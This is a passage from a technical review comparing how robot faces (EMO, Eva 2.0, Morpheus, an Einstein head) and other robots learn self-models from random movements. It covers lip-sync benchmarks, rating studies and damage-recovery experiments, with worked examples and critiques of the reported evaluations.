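| Jaw driven by loudness | 0.6855 | 0.8295 | 0.9016 |

ROSE's error is 12 to 22 percent lower than that of EMO's network. Both have far lower errors than the simple methods, which rank in the same order as in Hu's test. This supports EMO's method, because it worked on a face that Hu's team didn't design. The figures don't show that it worked better on EMO than on the other robot, because the size of an error depends on how the encoder spreads out its codes.

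ROSE's lead isn't evidence against babbling, because ROSE also learned to control its motors from the robot's random movements, as EMO did. The two systems differ mainly in how they set goals. In ROSE, one network turns sound or text directly into a code for facial movement, without making a target video. A second network, the one trained by babbling, turns that code into motor commands.

Fu and colleagues set up EMO's network themselves as a competitor to ROSE, so they had more reason to tune ROSE. The clips are also a poor test of lip closure, because the actor says or sings "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", which each contain one *b* and no *p*, *m*, *f*, *v* or *w*.

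On the second clip, the errors for landmark matching, random commands and loudness are each 8.6 or 8.7 percent higher than on Hu's second passage. This is hard to explain, because with a different face, a different sentence and a retrained system, one would expect the three errors to change by different amounts. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to want to see the raw data.

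Viewers also rated the clips on a scale from one to five. Fu and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

| Method | Realism | Emotional resonance | Lip sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| EMO's network | 2.98 | 2.73 | 3.40 |
| Landmark matching | 1.72 | 1.66 | 2.05 |
| Jaw driven by loudness | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Random commands | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.38 |

These ratings show how good people thought each method was, while Hu's survey recorded only which one people preferred. EMO's network got a middling mark for realism and a somewhat better one for lip sync, though on a robot it was not designed for. Viewers preferred landmark matching to loudness, the reverse of Hu's survey, so that order may depend on the robot or on the question.

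Fu and colleagues also report that going directly from movement codes to motors, as ROSE does, raised their robot's speed from 15 to 60 frames a second. They credit this to skipping image generation, landmark extraction, smoothing and the transfer of movement from one face to another. They don't say that 15 frames a second is the speed of EMO's network, which doesn't extract landmarks, so the figures are not a direct comparison of ROSE and EMO.

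### Comparing the mouth with people or with sound

Li and colleagues tested their rule-based Chinese system against human speech in April 2026. They recorded people reading four five-character sentences, including one full of *b*, *p* and *m* sounds. Then they compared the readers' jaw opening with the jaw movement their program calculated from the audio.

The correlation averaged 0.595, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. A simpler version, which moved in straight lines between fixed poses, reached only 0.155. The full program did less well at the ends of sentences, where its movement stops with the sound while a person's mouth keeps moving briefly.

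These figures describe the program's output before it reaches the motors. Li and colleagues show the physical robot in pictures and video but give no score for it, so their test checks the planned movement against people but not whether the robot carries it out. Hu's test checks only whether the robot carries out a plan, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared. Li's team also tested their system only against simpler versions of itself.

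Another option is to score a video of the robot directly against the sound. *SingingBot* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a singing robot, and Zhang and colleagues did it for their automatically designed faces. Both used lip sync error distance, where lower is better. It relies on a network trained on videos of people, much like Wav2Lip's expert. The measure may be inaccurate for silicone lips, but copying a bad target doesn't improve the score. Hu and colleagues could have added it to their test.

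### Tests still missing

The tests don't compare EMO's learned network with a careful hand calibration of the same face, which would be the most useful addition. Both systems would receive the same target video, but an engineer would set the motor positions for the second, as Li's team did. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of EMO's success comes from learning and how much from a well-designed mouth.

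The closest evidence comes from *SingingBot*. Xu and colleagues hand-wrote rules for turning facial movements into motor positions, then scored the robot on 40 singing clips. Their full system had an error distance of 11.10, compared with 12.43 for a learned mapping, but it also took its facial movements from a better source, a video generator trained on a large collection of human footage. When the hand-written rules received the same kind of input as the learned mapping, their error distance rose to 13.07, slightly worse than the learned mapping's.

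Zhang and colleagues decided by hand which facial movements should control which group of motors, then trained a small network for each group. This gave a lower error distance (10.61) than a single network that had to learn those connections (12.68). EMO might also benefit from having such connections set by hand.

Hu and colleagues don't report what happens when EMO gets a new skin, which may stretch differently. They could test this well by removing and refitting the old skin, then fitting a new one, and measuring the lip error after each change, before any retraining. If the error rose, the robot could babble again, and the team could record how many new frames it needed to bring the error back down.

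Relearning might not take long. Zhang and colleagues needed only 3,000 commands to learn the controls for each new head, with about 15 minutes of recording and 8 minutes of training. But EMO's method has more to relearn, because a new skin could change how the face looks in pictures as well as how it moves. The autoencoder might therefore need retraining along with the network that controls the motors.

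A worn motor is a harder test, because EMO's network gets no feedback from the real face while the robot speaks. The team could imitate wear by limiting the jaw to 90 percent of its travel, then measure lip closures before and after a new round of babbling. Other robots from the same lab have relearned their movements after damage, but Hu and colleagues don't report trying this with EMO's lips.

The EMO researchers didn't test whether the lips help people understand speech, which is one of their reasons for building them. *Body-conductive acoustic sensors in human-robot communication* (Heracleous, Ishi and colleagues, 2012) reports such a test with Geminoid HI-1, an android that a person operates and speaks through remotely. Ten students listened to words and chose between two similar options for each. In quiet surroundings, they scored 92.2 percent when the robot's lips moved and 87.5 percent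 when the lips were still. With background noise, the scores were 82.2 and 79.7 percent. Geminoid's lips only opened and closed in this test, so EMO's lips, which have ten degrees of freedom, might help listeners more, or might confuse them if the shapes are wrong.

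## Earlier robot faces that learned from their own image

In 2009, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had a robot head that looked like Albert Einstein learn from its own random movements. This was twelve years before the Columbia lab published work on its first face of this kind.

### An Einstein head and 500 random faces

In *Learning to Make Facial Expressions*, Wu, Butko and colleagues (2009) wanted to replace the work of setting a robot's expressions by hand. Hanson Robotics had built the robot head they used, with 31 servo motors under a rubbery skin, and supplied it with hand-set expressions. Setting expressions this way took experts many hours of trial and error, and they had to recalibrate the face whenever a servo failed or began to behave differently.

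Their alternative was "expression-babbling". Babies seem to learn to control their bodies by trying out movements, and Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani had similarly used random limb movements to teach AIBO, a robot dog, about its own body. But a soft face is much harder to predict than AIBO's rigid limbs, which follow well-known physics.

People can feel what their faces are doing, but the Einstein head had no touch or stretch sensors. Wu's team instead used a camera and CERT, a program developed at the same university to analyze human expressions. For each picture, CERT estimated the strength of 12 action units, which are facial movements cataloged by the psychologist Paul Ekman, such as raising the inner eyebrows or wrinkling the nose.

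A computer picked each servo's position at random from its safe range, and the head made 500 faces this way. The team left out the motors for the neck, jaw and gaze, because CERT's action units didn't cover them. They also switched off two motors after random commands made servos pull against each other and burn out. That left 21. For each of these, the team fitted a simple formula:

$$s_i = c_{i,1}a_1 + c_{i,2}a_2 + \dots + c_{i,12}a_{12} + b_i$$

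Here $s_i$ is the position of motor *i*, and $a_1$ to $a_{12}$ are CERT's readings. The constants $c$ and $b$ come from the 500 faces, which are plenty of data for 13 constants per motor. This is an inverse model, like EMO's, and the head learned it in less than an hour. To raise the inner eyebrows, the program took CERT's readings for the robot's neutral face, added 1 to the reading for the inner-eyebrow action unit, and calculated the motor positions.

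On faces that the model had not trained on, its predicted motor positions had a correlation with the real ones of 0.72 for the upper face and 0.50 for the lower face. Wu and colleagues suspected that the robot's mustache interfered with CERT's readings, or that the lower face didn't follow a linear formula. Twelve readings also can't determine 21 independent motor positions. Even with a perfect analyzer and a perfectly linear face, the formulas could account for at most 12/21, or 57 percent, of the motors' variation on average. That limits the average correlation to 0.76, so the measured correlations are closer to the best possible result than they look.

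The model also found combinations that a person might miss. Someone setting the motors by hand to lower the brow would probably use only the two inner-eyebrow motors. The model also closed the upper eyelid a little, which matches the description in Ekman's manual. The head had no chin motor, but the model used three lip motors to produce something like a raised chin. The researchers' own impression was that the learned movements looked more realistic than the ones that came with the robot, though UC San Diego's *Robot Learns to Smile and Frown* (2009) reports that some of the expressions were still awkward.

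The learned expressions came out symmetrical even though the random faces were lopsided. Wu's team attributed this to CERT, whose training pictures showed mostly symmetrical faces. The linear formula may also have helped. If a reading is the sum of the two eyebrows' heights, it doesn't show which eyebrow is higher, so the best linear guess moves both by the same amount.

One servo burned out during the work, and the researchers ran the experiment without it. The model compensated with nearby motors, but it never had to detect a fault and adapt to it.

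The university's announcement adds that the robot could see itself in a mirror, while the paper describes only a video camera. The accounts of EMO differed in the same way seventeen years later.

### Eva and the picture in between

Eva, Columbia's first expressive robot face, did not learn; it had six preset expressions, for joy, sadness, surprise, anger, fear and disgust. *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020) contains the plans for the head, which other researchers could build for about $900. Of its 25 servos, 12 pulled on the silicone skin through steel wires and could move it by up to 15 millimeters. Eva spoke by opening and closing its mouth while a computer voice played.

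In *Smile Like You Mean It* (2021), Chen, Hu and colleagues replaced the presets with a learned system that copied a person's expression. Boyuan Chen, then a PhD student, led the software work on this version, Eva 2.0. The second author, Yuhang Hu, later led the work on EMO. Nobody had the obvious training data, which was human expressions paired with the motor commands that reproduce them on the robot. The team wanted to avoid the labor of making these pairs by hand.

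Their solution was to put a picture of Eva between the person and the motors. A program called OpenPose first finds 53 landmarks on the person's face, such as the corners of the mouth. Because people's faces and Eva's have different proportions, another step rescales each coordinate:

$$\frac{r - r_0}{r_1 - r_0} = \frac{h - h_0}{h_1 - h_0}$$

Here *h* is the landmark's position on the person, which ranges from $h_0$ to $h_1$, and *r* is its position on the robot, which ranges from $r_0$ to $r_1$. Suppose the corner of a person's mouth moves between 200 and 240 pixels from the left edge of the picture, and Eva's between 150 and 170. A human mouth corner at 230 is three quarters of the way along its range, so the formula puts Eva's at 165.

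A generative model then produces an image of Eva making the expression. It also receives a photograph of Eva at rest, so it only has to predict what changes. Finally, an inverse model turns the image into motor commands.

Both networks could learn from a single session of motor babbling, in which Eva made 16,000 random faces in front of a camera. OpenPose found the landmarks in each picture. The generative model learned to produce the picture from the landmarks, and the inverse model learned to produce the command from the picture. Training required no human faces and no longer used CERT's list of human expressions.

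Each of Eva's ten skin motors could take one of five positions, which gives 9.8 million combinations, the same as the rough estimate for EMO's lips. Eva tried at most 0.16 percent of them. The inverse model chose one of the five positions for each motor instead of calculating an exact angle. This helps when two different commands produce the same face, because the network picks a position from one command instead of averaging the two. But it chooses for each motor separately, so it could still combine the jaw position from one command with the lip position from the other.

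Chen and colleagues tested how often each method chose the right position for a motor and how far its commands were from the right ones:

| Method | Correct positions | Command error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model with real pictures | 75.9% | 0.53 |
| Full system with generated pictures | 54.6% | 0.83 |
| Full system, inverse model barely trained | 53.5% | 0.98 |
| Landmarks straight to commands | 52.8% | 1.03 |
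| Recorded face with the nearest landmarks | 49.3% | 0.98 |
| Recorded face nearest to the generated picture | 45.7% | 1.06 |
| Full system, inverse model untrained | 30.3% | 1.39 |

The full system did better than any other method that started from landmarks, but it still got almost half the positions wrong. Most of the errors came from the generated pictures, since the inverse model did much better with real ones. Generating a picture first raised the share of correct positions by less than two percentage points compared with going straight from landmarks to commands. Command error improved more, which means the system's wrong answers tended to be closer to the right ones.

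It is a little surprising that the picture helped, because the generative model draws it from the landmarks and a fixed photograph, so it can't contain any information about the expression that the landmarks don't. The picture can only have helped by making the problem easier to learn.

The untrained network's score is also odd. Chen's team gives the random baseline as 20 percent, the expected score for guessing among five equally common positions. But the untrained network scored 30.3 percent on both real and generated pictures. A network that gives nearly the same answer to every picture would do this if some positions were more common than others in the test data. In that case, 30 percent is a fairer baseline than 20.

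The team tested Eva on human expressions using 380 frames from an expression database and online videos. Eva's landmarks were closer to the people's rescaled landmarks than those of random faces were. The robot responded within 0.18 seconds. The researchers didn't ask viewers whether they recognized the expressions.

Eva 2.0's mechanics limited what it could learn, and more babbling would not have changed that. Nylon cords ran from the inside of the skin to servos in the back of the skull. Pouting was difficult because cords can only pull. Smirking was impossible because the cords worked in symmetrical pairs.

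### A smile before the smile

A robot that copies people's expressions is always late. Even if the computer needs only a fifth of a second, the motors still need time to move, and by then the person's smile may be fading. To smile at the same time as the person in the 2024 experiment, EMO had to start moving before the person's smile appeared.

EMO's head differed from Eva's in having rigid parts instead of cords, magnets to hold the skin, and 26 motors. Evarts reports that EMO spent a few hours making random faces in front of a camera to build its self-model. According to *Data and trained models for*, the inverse model took facial landmarks and returned motor commands. This means the team had dropped the generated picture used with Eva and gone back to the direct route, which had done slightly worse on Eva.

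There were probably far fewer recordings as well. Zhang and colleagues, who built Morpheus, describe their own 5,000 samples as five times the size of the 2024 EMO dataset, which would put EMO's at about 1,000. That number was more reasonable because EMO made only symmetrical faces and its model treated the upper and lower halves of the face separately, as Zhang's team also did. If symmetry left 13 independent movements with five positions each, there would be 1.2 billion combinations. Splitting the movements into a group of six and a group of seven would leave 15,625 combinations in one and 78,125 in the other. However, a model split this way misses any effect of the mouth on the skin around the eyes.

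A second network predicted the person's expression from nine video frames, each with two coordinates for each of 113 landmarks, or 2,034 numbers in all. It produced the landmarks of the coming expression, which the inverse model could turn into commands. The network relied on small early movements, such as the corners of the mouth starting to rise. *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024) reports that it could predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiled. If EMO needed as long as Eva to choose its command, the motors would have about two thirds of a second to move.

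The team trained the predictor on nearly 800 videos of people and then ran thousands of tests with hundreds of other videos. Science News reports that EMO predicted the right expression and made it in sync with the person more than 70 percent of the time. The expressions included smiles, frowns and raised eyebrows.

A success rate like this gives very different mistakes equal weight. Failing to return a smile is a small lapse, but smiling at someone who is about to frown could be unpleasant. The rate also depends on the mix of clips. If 60 percent of them ended in a smile, a robot that always smiled would be right 60 percent of the time.

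A video also can't react to the robot. In a conversation, EMO's early smile might cause the smile it predicted. Hod Lipson had seen something like this with Eva, which once gave him a big smile in the lab. He knew the smile was purely mechanical, he recalled in Columbia Engineering's *The Robot Smiled Back* (2021), but he found himself "reflexively smiling back."

In *Teaching robots the art of human social synchrony* (2024), Rachael Jack, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, welcomed the step from copying to synchrony but asked whether it would make people trust the robot more, or whether something would still feel off. She suggested varying exactly when EMO's smile starts and measuring how people respond. This would test the experiment's assumption that a simultaneous smile feels more genuine than a late one.

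### Morpheus searches for each face

Morpheus, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, followed in July 2025. It learned from random movements too, but its network was a forward model. Zhang and colleagues trained it for the 26 motors that shape expressions, leaving out those for the eyeballs, neck and tongue. They limited each motor's commands in advance so that the parts wouldn't collide. A camera recorded the robot making 5,000 random expressions, and a program reduced each to 468 landmarks.

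To make an expression, the computer first generates a virtual face and finds its landmarks, then searches for a command whose predicted landmarks match. For the toy mouth with two motors, the target has a gap of 0.21 and a width of 0.61, and the search starts with the jaw motor *a* at 0.5 and the corner motor *b* at 0. The forward model predicts a gap of 0.50 and a width of 0.90, so the two errors add up to 0.58.

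Raising *a* by 0.01 would increase the total error by 0.008, and raising *b* by 0.01 would reduce it by 0.0065. The program therefore lowers *a* and raises *b* in proportion to these effects. Moving to (0.34, 0.13) reduces the error to 0.38, and further steps can reduce it more. A neural network makes this efficient because a computer can calculate the effects of all 26 motors in one pass.

When two commands produce the same face, such a search moves toward one of them, depending on where it starts, rather than averaging them. But it has to be run again for every new face.

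Morpheus was meant to show emotion while speaking. Zhang's team had it say 100 sentences in each of four emotions and gave the 400 clips to a network that recognizes expressions. The network correctly identified 91 percent of the angry clips, 90 percent of the happy ones, 73 percent of the fearful ones and 66 percent of the disgusted ones, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. It labeled a quarter of the disgusted clips as fearful.

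The average was 80 percent. It fell to 64.5 percent without the cords that move the nose and cheeks, to 44.75 percent with only the eyebrows moving, and to 43 percent with only the mouth moving. The researchers take the last two results as a sign that eyebrows matter more than the mouth, but with 400 clips per version, a difference of less than two points could easily be chance.

These results are better evidence about the face as a whole than about its self-model, which the team didn't test against an inverse model. The team reports that the real face was within 0.95 millimeters of the virtual one at the cheeks and 0.26 millimeters at the nose, but gives no such figure for the lips. The lip errors it published, of about 2.4 to 2.5 millimeters, come from a comparison with animation programs and appear to describe the virtual face before any motor moves.

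Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) taught an android head to copy human faces from relatively few samples, then asked people to rate the learned mapping and one set by hand. The EMO and Morpheus teams did not make this comparison. People rated both mappings mostly positively. The researchers expect a combination of the two to work better still, so learning may be more useful as an addition to mapping by hand than as a replacement for it.

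### From smiles to speech

EMO's 2026 lip system kept the babbling and the inverse model but changed most of what surrounded them.

| Robot | Random faces | Description of the face | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 2009 | 500 | 12 action units | Single facial movements |
| Eva 2.0, 2021 | 16,000 | Picture of the robot | Copying expressions |
| EMO, 2024 | About 1,000 | 113 landmarks | Smiling along with a person |
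| Morpheus, 2025 | 5,000 | 468 landmarks | Speaking with emotion |
| EMO, 2026 | 20,000 frames | 16-number image code | Lip movements for speech |

Hu and colleagues stopped using landmarks because they leave out the teeth. That omission hardly matters for a smile, but it does for an *f* sound. Dropping landmarks was in a way a return to the approach of Eva 2.0, whose inverse model also worked from pictures of the robot's own face. Wav2Lip now supplied those pictures instead of Eva's generative model.

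The drawback of replacing Eva's generative model with Wav2Lip is that Wav2Lip was trained on human faces, so it can more easily generate a mouth shape that EMO can't make. Eva's model was trained only on faces Eva had made, which should have kept its images fairly close to what the motors could do.

Targets that show EMO's own face also avoid the rescaling from human to robot proportions, a weak point of landmark methods. Xu Chen and colleagues, who developed the robot Pengrui, found that differences in face shape disturb the copied expression. Fu and colleagues deal with the same problem in ROSE by using one movement code for people, digital humans and robots.

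Speech also required the robot to produce a sequence of poses, with its lips changing shape several times a second. At that speed, small jumps between neighboring commands show up as jitter. A smile is a single pose that has to arrive on time, and the face can hold it for a second or more. The 2024 inverse model worked from the landmarks of a single expression, while the 2026 network also uses the previous two commands and the next target frame.

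None of these systems learned where to look. Wu's and Zhang's teams excluded the motors that turn the eyes, and the 2026 EMO study trained only the lips. *Eye, Robot* (2026) notes that gaze has received less attention than expressions and speech in this kind of research. It presents a network that learns head and eye movements from people, though the robot inserts a stored movement whenever the network predicts a blink.

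The 2026 system also doesn't combine speech with EMO's earlier ability to predict the listener's face. Running both programs together wouldn't be enough, because a smile pulls the corners of the mouth back, while a *w* pushes them forward, and the same motors have to do both. Zhang's team handled this conflict by training the speech network for Morpheus on recordings of people talking with different emotions. EMO's babbling can show which mouth shapes lie between a smile and a *w*, but not which of them a smiling person would use.

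## The lab's self-models of whole bodies, from 2006 to 2025

Hod Lipson was working on robots that model their own bodies long before his group taught a face to copy expressions. Hu and colleagues write that EMO uses a "learned self-model" and cite four of these earlier projects, one from 2006, one from 2022 and two from 2025. They leave out a fifth in the same series, from 2019. All five robots had rigid limbs, and their models predicted something about the body from its movements. EMO's network works in the opposite direction, from a desired picture to a command, so it isn't obvious that "self-model" is the right name for it.

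### Fifteen guesses about a body

In 2006 Lipson was at Cornell University, where he, Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov built a robot with four legs and eight motorized joints. It had no camera, but two sensors measured how far its main body tilted, and a sensor in each joint confirmed that the motor had reached its commanded angle. The software started with eight limb parts and had to infer how they fitted together.

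Earlier robots had recovered from damage by trying out huge numbers of movements. Bongard told Scientific American that this would be no good for a planetary rover, which "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." The Cornell team moved most of the trial and error into a computer:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The computer creates 15 simulated robots with different bodies and adjusts them until their tilts come close to the recorded one.
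3. The computer searches for a new movement on which the 15 simulations disagree most about the tilt.
4. The real robot makes that movement, and the computer returns to step 2 with one more measurement.
5. After 16 rounds, the computer takes the most accurate simulation and searches for a way to make it walk. The real robot then tries that gait.

A run used about 262,000 simulations but only 16 real movements.

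The third step matters most. Suppose there are only three rival models, and they predict these tilts for two possible movements:

| Movement | Model A | Model B | Model C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend the front leg | 10° | 11° | 12° | 0.7 |
| Bend the back leg | 5° | 20° | −10° | 150 |

One way to measure disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the robot bends its front leg and tilts by 11 degrees, all three models are still nearly right, so the movement has taught it almost nothing. A tilt of 19 degrees when it bends its back leg would show that models A and C are clearly wrong.

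Bongard's team compared this method with two that used random movements, running each 30 times on the intact robot and 30 times after damage:

| Result | Random, modeled at the end | Random, modeled after each movement | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Error in the damaged leg's length | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

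The gap between 7 and 13 correct layouts could be luck, but the differences in error are much too large for that. The gain came from choosing the movements, since updating the models after each random movement brought no clear benefit before the damage.

Even the best method got the layout wrong in 17 of 30 runs, and the robot had no blueprint to check its models against. Models that agreed with one another tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.43, so the team used agreement as a partial substitute. They picked the run whose models agreed most and used its best model for the walking tests. The test results therefore reflect a good run rather than a typical one.

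The computer designed 30 gaits with that model. On the real robot, these gaits showed a clear forward trend, unlike 30 random movement patterns, but the distances differed from the predictions. Then the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The loop started again from the best model, detected the shorter leg, and produced a new gait that kept the robot moving forward.

After the damage, the computer could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, not how they fitted together. This made the search much easier, but it meant the computer could detect a shortened leg and not, say, an extra joint where a leg had cracked.

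Each model was a simulated body, so it could also predict quantities the robot had never measured. The robot had recorded only tilt, for example, but the simulation could predict how far a gait would carry it. A neural network trained to predict tilt could not have predicted distance, which was one reason the team did not use one.

EMO's babbling had no equivalent of the search for disagreement. Its rounds of refinement favored commands that were close to speech, which was useful for speech but didn't target the mouth shapes that the network predicted badly.

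### An arm that learned from random motion

By 2019 the lab was at Columbia and had switched to neural networks. Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson moved a robot arm with four degrees of freedom at random along about 1,000 paths and recorded 100 points on each, as Evarts describes in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (2019). A network learned from these points to predict where the arm would end up. After less than 35 hours of training, it was accurate to about four centimeters.

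Four centimeters is a large error for an arm that has to pick things up, but its effect depended on feedback. When the arm could correct its position between steps, it picked up objects and dropped them into a container with 100 percent success. When it had to carry out the whole movement from the model alone, the success rate fell to 44 percent. If a model is off by one centimeter in the same direction at every step, the gripper ends up ten centimeters off target after ten steps without correction, but only one centimeter off if the arm corrects its position between steps.

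The same model also let the arm write with a marker. The lab calls such a model *task-agnostic*, meaning that it learns from movements that serve no particular task and can then help with many. *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (2019) describes one method. A robot moves at random, and a network learns to predict its next state. Someone then defines a reward for a new task, such as moving forward, and a learning program uses the network's predictions to practice the task until it earns a high reward. The robot can then perform the task without having practiced it physically, so learning it takes only more computing time.

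In those simulations, the self-model cut the number of training examples a robot needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with larger reductions for more complex robots. The reduction may well be smaller on a physical robot, because real motors and joints are less predictable than simulated ones.

To imitate damage to the real arm, Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced one of its parts with a 3D-printed one that changed the length and angle of the gripper. The robot detected the change, moved at random again and retrained its model. It then resumed picking up objects with "little loss of performance", according to Evarts, who gives no figure for the loss.

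### Is this point inside the robot?

If a model predicts only the gripper's position, a robot can't use it to tell when its elbow is about to hit a shelf. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues set out to model the whole body without deciding in advance which parts would matter. The journal version, *Fully body visual self-modeling of robot morphologies*, appeared in July 2022.

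Their network answers one kind of question: if the joints are at these angles, where is this point in relation to the robot's surface? In symbols,

$$s = F(C(X),\, K(A))$$

Here *X* is a point in space, given by three coordinates, and *A* is the list of joint angles. One small network, *C*, processes the point, another, *K*, processes the angles, and a third, *F*, combines them. The output *s* is a signed distance, which is positive outside the body, zero on its surface and negative inside.

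A toy arm shows how to plan with this. The arm is a straight bar that is 1 meter long and 10 centimeters thick and turns around one end. We ask about the point 0.6 meters to the right of the pivot and 0.6 meters above it:

| Angle of the arm | Signed distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.55 m | The arm is far away |
| 30° | 0.17 m | The arm is close |
| 41.6° | 0.00 m | The arm touches the point |
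| 45° | −0.05 m | The point is inside the arm |

To touch the point, a program raises the angle until the answer reaches zero. If the point belongs to an obstacle, the program avoids all angles that give zero or less. It uses the same network for both plans, and the arm doesn't need to move during planning.

The real arm was a WidowX 200, and the network took four joint angles as its input. Five depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible surface, recorded the arm from four sides and from above. Software merged their views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface. The team collected 7,888 poses this way at about eight seconds each, which took roughly 17.5 hours. Training took about a day on one graphics processor. The finished network took up only 1.1 megabytes because it stores a rule for computing the arm's shape instead of a separate shape for every pose.

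Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of about one percent of the workspace. They tested three planning tasks in simulation, with 100 trials each, and also demonstrated them on the real arm. In the easiest task, the arm had to touch a ball four centimeters wide with any part of its surface. The program started from thousands of different poses and adjusted the joint angles step by step to bring the arm's surface to the ball, which took about three seconds.

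In the next task, only the end of the arm could touch the ball, so the program also had to identify which part of the body was the end. The team reused the part of the network that processes joint angles and trained two small layers on top of it. The resulting network located the end to within about 0.5 centimeters. An identical network trained from scratch on the same data was off by 1.3 centimeters. Learning the shape of the whole body had evidently given the first network some information about how the joints work.

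In the third task, the arm had to get around a block 20 centimeters wide. A standard planning program built a path from random movements, using the self-model to check each pose for collisions. It found a path in 95 of the 100 trials, and 92 of those paths were actually free of collisions. Chen's team reports a success rate of 96.8 percent, which excludes the five trials without a path. The rate across all 100 trials was 92 percent.

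As printed, the collision rule appears to miss some collisions. It adds up the network's outputs for points all over the block and reports a collision if the total is close to zero or below. If the gripper enters one corner of the block, a few outputs are slightly negative, but most of the others are larger and positive, so the total would stay well above zero. Checking only the smallest output would detect the collision. The good results suggest that the team's program handled such cases or that they were rare.

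### Finding out what broke

Earlier robots in the series could detect that something had changed, and the 2022 arm could also narrow down the cause. When the network's predictions stopped matching what the cameras recorded, the computer searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's actual shape. If it commands a joint to go to 20, 50 and 70 degrees, but the shape fits best with that joint at 90 each time, the motor is probably broken. If all the angles match the commands but the shape still differs from the prediction, the body itself has changed.

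The researchers tested both cases, first by unplugging a motor and then by attaching a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The computer identified each problem from a single three-dimensional scan, but the method assumes that only one of the two has occurred. It could misdiagnose an arm with both a bent link and a failed motor, and the team left such combinations for future work.

Correcting the model took 50 new scans and about eight minutes of retraining. At eight seconds a scan, recording would add roughly seven minutes, for a total of about 15 minutes. The team checked that the new model matched the changed body but did not repeat the three planning tasks with it.

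### A legged robot with its own camera

Surrounding a robot with five cameras is impractical outside a laboratory. Hu, Boyuan Chen and Lipson instead mounted a single camera with a first-person view on a robot whose legs were driven by 12 motors. They posted the first version of *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* in July 2022 and published the final one in 2025.

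Such a camera mostly shows the robot's surroundings. As the robot steps forward or turns, the view shifts, and the shift contains information about how the body moved. A network learned to predict the motion an action would produce. Like the 2006 model, it represents what the body does, but it has no explicit legs or joints that a person could inspect.

To move, the robot compares 100 candidate actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. With three candidates and invented numbers, the predictions might be:

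| Action | Forward movement | Turn to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | 0° |
| 2 | 1 cm | 20° |
| 3 | 3 cm | −5° |

A robot that needs to go forward picks action 1, and one that needs to turn left picks action 2. Both use the same network and differ only in the rule for choosing an action. But the robot can't do better than the best of its candidates. If none of the 100 actions is a good left turn, even perfect predictions won't give it one.

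The researchers describe the model as learned "without any prior knowledge of robot morphology", meaning the shape of the robot's body. The network didn't receive a description of the robot directly, but it was trained in simulation, and someone had to write that description for the simulator. This is a more modest achievement than learning everything from a physical body, as the 2019 arm did.

They also tested the robot with a broken leg. The model's predictions no longer matched the robot's motion, which revealed the damage. Retraining adapted the model to the changed body.

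### A three-dimensional arm from flat pictures

Hu, Lin and Lipson returned to an outside camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; final version February 2025), but they needed only one, which recorded color video without depth. Like Chen's network, theirs takes a point in space and a set of joint angles and predicts whether the robot's body occupies that point. Their network is smaller, at 333 kilobytes.

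The difficulty is that a flat picture doesn't show how far away anything is. The network therefore makes two predictions for each point, its density σ (whether the body fills it) and its visibility α (whether the camera can see it). The program follows a line from the camera through each pixel of the image, checks 64 points along it, and adds up the products:

$$\text{pixel} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,\alpha_k$$

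Suppose the line has just four points and the arm fills the second and third. The densities are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The camera can see the first two points, but the front of the arm hides the rest, so the visibilities are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The sum is 1, so the pixel shows the robot. Without the visibilities, the sum would be 2, but each pixel in a silhouette can only be 0 or 1. The program compares the predicted silhouette with the real one and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

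One view of one pose could fit many different bodies. But when the arm turns at its base, the camera sees it from another side, much as if the arm had stayed still and the camera had moved around it. The researchers built this equivalence into the network. Before processing a point, the program rotates it to undo the first two joint angles:

$$X' = (R_{\text{pitch}}(A_1)\,R_{\text{yaw}}(A_0))^{-1} X$$

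The two *R*s are the rotations of the base joints. Because the formula already contains them, the network doesn't have to learn how two of the arm's four joints work. The abstract's claim that the method eliminates the need for "kinematic priors", or advance knowledge of how the joints move the body, is therefore fair only for the other two joints.

The recording conditions also helped. The arm was black and blue against a plain background, which made its silhouette easy to extract. Each joint could move from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 9 degrees, giving 21 positions per joint and 194,481 combinations. The researchers used 12,000 images, covering about 6 percent of the combinations. EMO's frames cover at most 0.2 percent of a much coarser grid.

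Unlike EMO's camera, the arm's camera saved a picture only when sensors showed that every joint was within half a degree of its target. If a joint took longer than a second to get there, the program treated this as a collision and stopped moving the arm in that direction. The arm's images therefore come with measured positions, while EMO's come with commanded positions that the face may not have reached.

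Early in training, the network often predicted that the robot wasn't there, because most of each silhouette image is black background and an empty prediction gives a low error. Hu, Lin and Lipson restarted the training whenever this happened and used only the middle of the image for the first 200 rounds.

The finished model guided an arm along a three-dimensional spiral and around obstacles. Several sets of joint angles can put the end of an arm in the same place, so the program chose the set that required the least movement from the previous pose. EMO's network uses its last two commands to make a similar choice.

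The team measured accuracy by comparing predicted and real images because it had no separate way to measure the physical arm's 3D shape, a limitation it acknowledges. An error that barely changes the silhouette, such as placing part of the arm slightly too far from the camera, would have little effect on the score.

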